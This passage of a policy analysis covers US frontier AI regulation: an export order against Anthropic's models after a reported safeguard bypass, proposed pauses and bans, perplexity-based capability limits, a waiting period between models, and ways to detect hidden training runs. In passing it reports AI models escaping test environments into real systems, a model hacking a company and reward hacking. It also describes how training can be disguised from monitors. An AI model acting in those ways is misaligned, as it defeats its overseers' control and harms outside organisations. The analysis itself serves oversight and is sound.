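Both grounds are doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though the weights never left Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which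 would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that at least some lawmakers think the department lacks that power now.

The military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry would support restrictions aimed at those services much better than it would support a worldwide ban.

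Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the statute allows. Lutnick lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the company had little left to win.

### What set off the order

The administration has not published its reasons, so most of what is known comes from people with an interest in the outcome. Officials apparently believed that the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

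Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds two more versions. A security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". According to a single-source report, officials feared that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic said that the government had never raised the issue.

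These explanations call for different remedies. A flaw in Fable's safeguards can be repaired, perhaps within days, and gives little reason to restrict Mythos. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, the first step would be to find and close its accounts. Unless the order states a reason, no one can tell whether the restriction fits the problem.

Anthropic said that officials should have the power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions. It also argued that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its launch without finding a single method that defeated all its safeguards. A group of cybersecurity experts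 wrote to the government asking it to reverse the decision.

The argument for the order deserves more weight than the administration's silence gave it. An order cannot take back a capability that an adversary has already copied, so waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. Hoefer thinks this is a serious reason to restrict a model for what it can do, even when other models can do something similar. Reddie suggests that Anthropic's decision to shut off access for everyone may also have had a political purpose, since it made the order look as disruptive as possible. But the company had received a letter on a Friday evening threatening criminal penalties, and it is hard to see what else it could safely have done that night.

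### The June facts under section 8

If section 8 had been in force and Lutnick had used it, he would have had to warn Anthropic before acting or explain in writing why he could not. Failing to warn the company would have been hard to justify, because officials probably had time to call. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and officials had been discussing the Amazon report among themselves. Lutnick would also have had to describe in the order the dangerous conduct and what would end the restrictions, and the June 12 letter included neither.

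The later steps would have followed this timetable:

| Step | Latest date |
| --- | --- |
| Lutnick sends the order to four congressional committees | June 15 |
| Anthropic asks for a hearing | June 22 |
| Lutnick answers a request to lift the order, if Anthropic makes it on June 13 | June 27 |
| Lutnick decides after a hearing, if Anthropic asks for one on June 13 | July 13 |
| The provisional order expires | July 27 |

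The actual dispute was over by June 30, so Section 8 would not have guaranteed Anthropic a hearing in time, and no court could have considered whether the evidence was good enough. The company's customers were better off under the export order in this one respect, because Legion LegalTech could go to court within two weeks. The useful protections in a short dispute would have been the warning, the written reasons and the 14-day limit on answering a request to lift the order.

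Section 8 would also have allowed a much narrower order. Lutnick could have blocked Fable from working on code until Anthropic repaired the safeguard, and left it available for everything else. That order would not have required sorting users by nationality, the requirement that forced the worldwide shutdown.

The evidence made public would not have justified a final order, because it showed only a few minor flaws that defenders already knew about. The test is whether Fable or Mythos gave help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available, and whether this created a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster costing more than $1 billion or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A single cyberattack can do that much damage. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion, but the flaws in the public evidence were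 far less serious.

It is harder to say whether a provisional order would have been justified, because the secretary needs only a preliminary determination and the bill does not say how much evidence that takes. Mythos could clearly help with serious attacks. A credible report that anyone could reach those abilities through Fable might have justified a few days' restriction while officials checked it. Once Anthropic had shown that the technique was narrow, Lutnick would have had to lift the order. However, the public record comes mostly from Anthropic, and officials may have had secret evidence of something worse. They would have had to show it to the company at a hearing, where the bill makes no exception for classified information. This requirement is fair to the developer, but it might tempt a secretary to leave intelligence reports out of the stated reasons for an order.

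The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's argument that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing would have succeeded. Help counts toward a catastrophic risk only if it is "not publicly available", and anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", which would rule out GPT-5.5. The government could argue that this exception would be pointless if help from other AI models already counted as public. Congress should decide deliberately whether such help counts. If it does, each new model can be as dangerous as the most dangerous one already on sale, but if it doesn't, the secretary could single out one company for an ability that all its competitors sell.

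The bill's requirement for technical evidence is also easy to avoid. Before issuing a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the secretary has published. If there are none, the requirement does not apply. Hoefer found no published standard in June linking CAISI's test results to particular restrictions, so Lutnick could have issued even a final order without a technical assessment. Requiring the department to publish its methods by a fixed date would solve this.

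Section 8 might not have prevented the June letter. The sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the section as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make any other action on that ground unenforceable, even one by the president. But Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, gave no further reason, and did not mention catastrophic risk. The government could have said that section 8 did not apply, and Anthropic would have had to prove what officials were really worried about. The sponsors could close much of this gap by requiring the government to state its reasons whenever it restricts a frontier model, whichever law it uses.

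Informal pressure would be even harder to control. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, so there was no order to challenge. Two weeks earlier, officials had shown that they could act against a company without asking first. Limiting GPT-5.6's customers also did not prevent the Hugging Face breach in July, which involved the model but began inside OpenAI.

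## General pauses, bans and speed limits

A general rule would bind every developer without officials having to make a case against a particular model, as they must to issue an emergency order. The proposals range from a criminal ban on superintelligence to a two- or three-month wait before developers may use a new model to help build its successor.

### The pause and what would end it

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would first pause all training, modification and fine-tuning of systems above the bill's compute limit of 10^25 operations. The pause would last until the new department was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate. Developers could then resume work under the department's approval process.

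The length of the pause would therefore depend on how fast the president, the Senate and the department moved. If the department took as long as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did to bring its main mortgage rule into effect, the pause would last three and a half years. A president who disliked the law could instead end the pause within months by issuing minimal rules.

Read literally, the pause would stop a company from retraining a model it already sells to fix a new jailbreak. It would also stop much alignment research, because researchers often study a model's behavior by fine-tuning it and seeing what changes. The sponsors should exempt both kinds of work, or the pause would delay the research it is meant to allow time for.

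The choice of 10^25 matters more than it seemed to a few weeks ago. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Outsiders had generally assumed that the year's flagship models were above that figure. A pause at 10^26 would have let Anthropic train most of these models, which would also have fallen below the thresholds in S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that many took far less than 10^26, so a few might fall below even a 10^25 threshold.

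### The permanent ban and its penalties

The ban on superintelligence would continue after the pause. According to Tom's Guide, it would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system. A company that violated the pause or the ban, or tried to get around either, would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected to the violation.

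Certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law, and individuals acting without a company, could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But someone building a nuclear weapon knows what it is, while a developer might not know whether a model is superintelligent even after testing it.

### Testing the definition on a current model

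When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, they defined artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on September 23, they described it more narrowly as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". In both versions, a system also counts if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

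OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, which makes it a good test case. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. If Brockman was right, Astra may have met the "match or exceed" definition that day.

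The later wording sets a higher bar but doesn't specify which humans to compare the model with. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) used benchmark results to compare models with several tiers of human skill. By summer 2026 the leading models had passed every tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps, they were roughly level with skilled generalists. In fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fourth axis covers older question-and-answer tests.

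These models are probably ahead of an average person on at least three of the four axes, which would make them illegal by that comparison, but they are clearly ahead of experts only in science, so they would probably be legal if experts were the standard. Their legality also depends on how a court divides human thought into domains, because physics, chemistry and medicine could each count as one. The index is also uncertain, since results existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark.

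A court would probably give some weight to the word "superintelligence" and compare the model with experts, which would make Astra legal. But a developer who relied on that guess would risk prison, and legality would be harder to judge with each more capable model.

To show that its model complies with the bill, a developer would need tests that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that such tests are becoming scarce and suggests unsolved research problems as one replacement. Failing those problems would be weak evidence of compliance under this bill, because nearly all humans fail them too.

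The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is no easier to apply, because nobody can directly test whether an AI could do it. Officials would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities such as hacking and evading shutdown. In Britain, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel uses a similar idea. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would restrict AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. This wording avoids comparing AI with human intelligence, but a court would still have to decide how much of that ability is too much.

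The department could remove much of the doubt by publishing a list of tests and cutoff scores and by giving developers a binding answer before an expensive training run. The cutoffs would be somewhat arbitrary, but people would know what counted as a crime.

### Whether to stop at all

The sponsors' best argument rests on the companies' own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders pointed out that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. All three companies have since lost control of models during tests. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude models escaped outside firms' test environments and got into the real systems of three organizations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error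 gave it internet access.

Some people inside the companies also want the ban. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

Amodei supports slowing AI development but not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out, and asked Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everybody. Mowshowitz also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks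 Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't.

This last disagreement matters most, because a long pause mainly delays medical and scientific progress if Amodei is right about safety, but people may never benefit from that progress if he is wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

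### A moratorium on data centers

Sanders took a less direct approach in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 4214. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, even if construction was already under way.

A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if its maximum power is above 20 megawatts and it either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of machines. These physical tests are easy to apply, but they also cover some Energy Department supercomputers used for science and nuclear weapons research, which are liquid-cooled and draw more than 20 megawatts. The department would not be able to upgrade them.

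The 20-megawatt limit is low. If leading chips from 2023 each need about 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of networking and cooling, 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. At 40% utilization, they would perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

But the moratorium would leave existing chips in use. A developer with 100,000 of them could complete a new 10^26 run every month throughout the moratorium. It could also train larger models by moving chips from serving customers to training. The bill would therefore slow the growth of training without capping it, and it would protect companies that already own large data centers from newcomers.

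The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities would need the power to reject them. Only the approval requirement has much to do with dangerous models, so the moratorium could continue long after Congress had dealt with safety.

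Sanders wrote the bill to protect workers and communities as well as to prevent a catastrophe. A construction freeze is easier to enforce than a limit on training, because inspectors can see a building site. But if the only aim is to prevent loss of control, a freeze is an expensive way to do it, because data centers also run AI for hospitals, schools and small businesses, which would all pay more as computing power became scarce.

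The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws, which at present is probably every country.

### Whether progress builds up during a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all the chips and methods that had accumulated, and the first new model might be far more capable than any that people had studied.

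Suppose the stock of chips grows by a factor of *c* each year and the efficiency of training methods by a factor of *g*. After a pause of *t* years, developers could increase effective compute in one step by a factor of:

(c × g)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power of chips doubles each year and training methods become three times as efficient. A one-year pause would then be followed by a sixfold jump in effective compute, and a two-year pause by a 36-fold jump. Without the pause, developers would have got at least as far by the same date, but in smaller steps, with time to examine the models in between. The danger of a pause is therefore that people would have less warning of what the eventual model could do.

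Progress would probably slow during a long pause. Investors would buy fewer chips if they didn't know when developers could use them, and researchers could not try out new methods at full scale. If chips contributed only a 1.3-fold gain each year and methods a 1.5-fold gain, the combined jump after a two-year pause would be less than fourfold.

The department could also lift the pause gradually. If it allowed a threefold increase immediately and another every six months, developers would need 18 months to use up a 36-fold surplus. Sanders and Casar's approval process could work this way, because the department would write the rules. Combining the pause with a construction freeze would limit the build-up of chips in the US, but not the accumulation of better methods.

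There is hardly any evidence of how much research would continue under a real pause. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. His forecast covers only one company and a short delay.

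AI could also speed up the search for training methods during a pause on large training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI might produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If a pause let today's models do this research, it could then end in a much larger jump than past growth rates suggest. The bill's ban on AI that builds AI would help prevent this if officials could enforce it.

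### OpenAI's rising ceilings

Altman and Brockman proposed a milder limit on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

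OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) had suggested a similar option, in which developers would agree on a maximum rate of growth in capability per year. The new proposal uses safety milestones instead of a yearly limit, so it would allow fast progress if safety research went well and none if it stalled.

To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity together with other tests. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. If the model was nearly certain and right, the loss is close to zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

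perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives a perplexity of 6.7. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki published the log-perplexity (average loss) of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, models became much better at hacking and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. He expects further big changes at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree not to go below a chosen figure until they reach a concrete safety milestone,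 such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

Better training methods weaken a limit on compute, but a limit on perplexity still stops the developer at the same point. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A developer can also measure loss during training and stop before crossing the limit.

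### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thanked Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But he doubted that pretraining loss could serve as the limit, mainly because it doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. He set OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index:

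| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and a ceiling on capabilities needs an upper bound. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

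Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score without doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, the smaller Haiku 5.5 had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 had 2.67, which suggests that getting more ability from smaller models could be less safe than training larger ones. This evidence is weak because the models may have recognized the tests.

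Developers could also manipulate the measure. They normally want the lowest possible loss, but under a limit they would want to keep the official figure high, for example by leaving material similar to the official test out of the training data.

Setting one limit for the whole industry would be hard because each developer measures loss on its own data. Microsoft's AI chief made the same point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki himself pointed out that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If it were 0.6, going from 1.0 to 0.9 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Equally spaced limits would therefore allow a larger proportional improvement at each step.

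The build-up problem applies here as well, because developers could spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But a series of limits handles this better than a pause that ends suddenly, since a developer that had saved up improvements could advance only as far as the next limit.

Most of Kaplan's criticism applies to using loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that loss does not count reasoning. Kaplan would use a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. The two positions are compatible. A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 or a capability score of 140, whichever came first, would have applied to o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

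Enforcement is a bigger problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not proposed an initial limit, anyone to verify compliance, or any consequence for breaking the agreement. Altman and Brockman say they paused training and testing of their most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. A voluntary agreement without inspections would leave them with the same uncertainty.

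### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei, writing a few hours before Altman and Brockman, asked for a federal law rather than an agreement among companies. His five principles include risk assessments, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The most novel is a "speed limit" that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more capable one.

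The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one faster than people can check the results. A new model may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. If it starts writing its successor's training code on the day it is finished, it could pass the flaw on. The wait would give people time to examine the model first.

For illustration, suppose that building a successor takes 120 days with the old model's help and 90 days with the new one's. During a 60-day wait, the developer completes half the work with the old model. The other half then takes 45 days with the new one, for a total of 105 days. With a wait of *w* days, up to 120, the total is:

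w + (1 − w/120) × 90

A 90-day wait gives 112.5 days. The delay is much shorter than the wait because work continues with the old model. The effect grows if the new model is a much better researcher, as the second row shows. All the figures are illustrative.

| Days needed with the new model's help | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90 | 93.5 | 105 | 112.5 |
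| 30 | 30 | 40.5 | 75 | 97.5 |

This is a sensible feature, because the rule would burden developers little while AI is a modest help and more as self-improvement sped up. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six successive models a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however good the models became. The wait would not limit how much better each model could be than the last. It would also have little effect once a model that had finished its wait could quickly build successors by itself, because the developer could keep using that model.

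Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and Amodei says it could get longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the first row of the example, a 14-day version would delay the successor by three and a half days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot check even this. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from the wait and decides what qualifies. The boundary is unclear because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The article also points out that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, could easily afford to comply with the law Amodei wants.

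Amodei wants a law because he agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Embedded evaluators could compare the date a model finished training with records of every job that used it, if they had full access to those records. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. The law would also need to limit the burden on smaller labs and set how much more capable a model must be before the wait applies. Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

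Casar responded to the plan by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A waiting period would still let companies build superintelligence eventually, as long as they waited between models.

Amodei's speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, which leaked in October, had considerably weaker provisions for stopping models. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of a disaster large enough to meet the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

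## Detecting large training runs and checking what developers report

Every compute threshold now in force relies on figures that developers report. In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the US and Britain lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's reported compute total or confirm that it had disclosed every large run. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for such checks, as Anthropic's recent disclosure about its 2026 models showed.

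An inspector has to find out whether a declared run used the amount of compute the developer reported, and whether the developer carried out any undeclared large runs. Checking a declared run is easier because the developer can hand over its records for testing. To rule out an undeclared run, the inspector needs evidence about all the developer's chips, including those it says were serving customers.

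### Why large runs are easier to find

Romney's 2024 bill would have made owners report every "covered data center". The U.S. Senate text defines one as machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP per second each, the same cutoff as in Biden's 2023 order. With only 1,000 such chips at 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would take

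10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds

or about eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

Large clusters also draw a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 leading chips draw about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a covered data center would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly the same as 80,000 American homes.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 | Time to reach 10^25 |
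| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 290 days |

Ten megawatts is also roughly the size above which outsiders can find a data center from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one analysis, in which a program identified every site above that size and missed all the smaller ones, which look much like other commercial buildings. A US agency would have better evidence, such as building permits, electricity contracts and sales records. Even without legal powers, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Developers can spread training over several sites, and researchers disagree about how much this weakens detection.

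### What an inspector could use

The ratings of readiness here draw partly on Ansari's assessment.

| Method | What the inspector receives | What it can show | How intrusive | How ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry and sales records | Serial numbers, buyers, locations | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Slightly | Sales data now; full registry within a few years |
| Cloud provider reports | Customers, chips rented, hours | Roughly how much compute each customer used | Moderately | Now |
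| Data-center registration | Owner and location, ideally capacity | Where a large run could happen | Slightly | Now |
| Power measurement | Readings from a site or a chip | Whether training is probably under way | Slightly for a site meter, more for chip probes | Meters now; recognizing training is experimental |
| Chip-hour accounting | Records of every job | Whether enough unexplained time remains for a large run | Moderately to very | Records exist; checks on them are immature |
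| Re-running a sample | Code, data, saved weights | Whether declared work happened as described | Very | Works on small models |
| On-chip mechanisms | Signed counts from each chip | How many operations the chip performed | Slightly | Years away |
| Resident evaluators | Access to staff, systems and records | Whether the records fit what people are doing | Very | Now |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Deliberate concealment | Slightly | Now |

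### Chips, data centers and cloud customers

A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and then to disposal. Very few companies make these chips or their memory, so officials could collect serial numbers at the source. Barnett expects this to be much easier than tracking down chips already sold. A chip could also confirm roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is close. Ansari cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a registry would show only who has enough chips for a large run, not what they are doing with them.

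Romney's bill would have required data-center owners to report only their name and the site's location, so officials would have had to find out separately how many chips were there and who used them. The cutoff was also rather high. Owners would not have had to report a site with 50,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. A cutoff of 10^19 operations per second would cover sites with 10,000 chips without creating much paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, though this is probably too low.

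When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records already contain most of the evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers use these records to total each customer's compute. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilization would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. This is below the usual US threshold, but large enough to justify an inquiry if the customer has declared nothing.

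The provider can do this calculation without seeing the customer's code or data. But it does not know what the customer has rented elsewhere, so providers would have to share their totals with each other or with the government. Romney's bill would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers only, so the checks would have missed an American startup. Google and Meta train on their own machines, so cloud records would reveal little about their training runs.

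### Recognizing training from its power use

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results, and repeat. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle, about once a second. A model answering customers receives requests at irregular times, so its power use fluctuates without a regular cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that can follow this beat even when its speed changes. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second and can sit outside the operator's control. But a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site.

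Judging a whole day's power readings together works better than judging each five-minute period separately. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective one escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but analyzing a full day's readings caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, that disguise increased the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. These results are promising, but all the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar power cycle could also set off the alarm.

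For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It identified training mainly from the moment when the chip updates the model's weights.

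They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. On first exposure to each disguise, the program detected at least 99% of the training for three of them and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would be expensive on a large run.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use, instead of a probe. In 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chip, this method identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect. The operator's own software collects the readings, so a government could trust them only if the chips protected them against tampering. For now, the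 method is better suited to a cloud provider checking on its customers than to a government checking on the provider.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording the work an operator had declared and then flagging anything that looked different. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The inspector would have to supervise the original recording closely, because a flawed recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of failure.

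One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large run occupies thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and look for many that occur at the same time. None of these three studies of individual chips used more than eight chips at once, so this approach is untested.

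### How much computing a power reading can rule out

It is harder to tell from power use how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format. The same amount of electricity could therefore reflect very different amounts of computing.

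They call the largest amount of undeclared computing that a power reading cannot exclude β, and express it as a fraction of what the chip could have done in that time at full speed. If declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, their main measurements give:

β = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the limit set by energy. It grows with *h* because nobody knows exactly how much energy the declared work needed, and more declared work means more uncertainty. The second is the limit set by time, since a chip fully busy with declared work cannot do anything else. The 2 allows for undeclared work in a number format that runs twice as fast.

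In the worst case, when *h* is 0.42, β is 1.16. The inspector then could not rule out as much undeclared work as the chip could have done in its declared format. That figure is a cautious upper limit, and hiding that much may not be possible in practice. But in real tests by Kimpson and colleagues, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity did not make its energy use look suspicious. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, even if the inspector can confirm that the declared work ran and which number format it used.

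The limit gets tighter when the inspector knows more:

- It falls to 0.34 if the inspector re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use.
- It falls to 0.071 if the undeclared work also has to resemble one of two realistic AI calculations that they measured.
- It falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also narrow down the power the chip uses apart from computing.

The first step works only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and there is no reliable way to check that yet. Without one, the limit stays at about 1.

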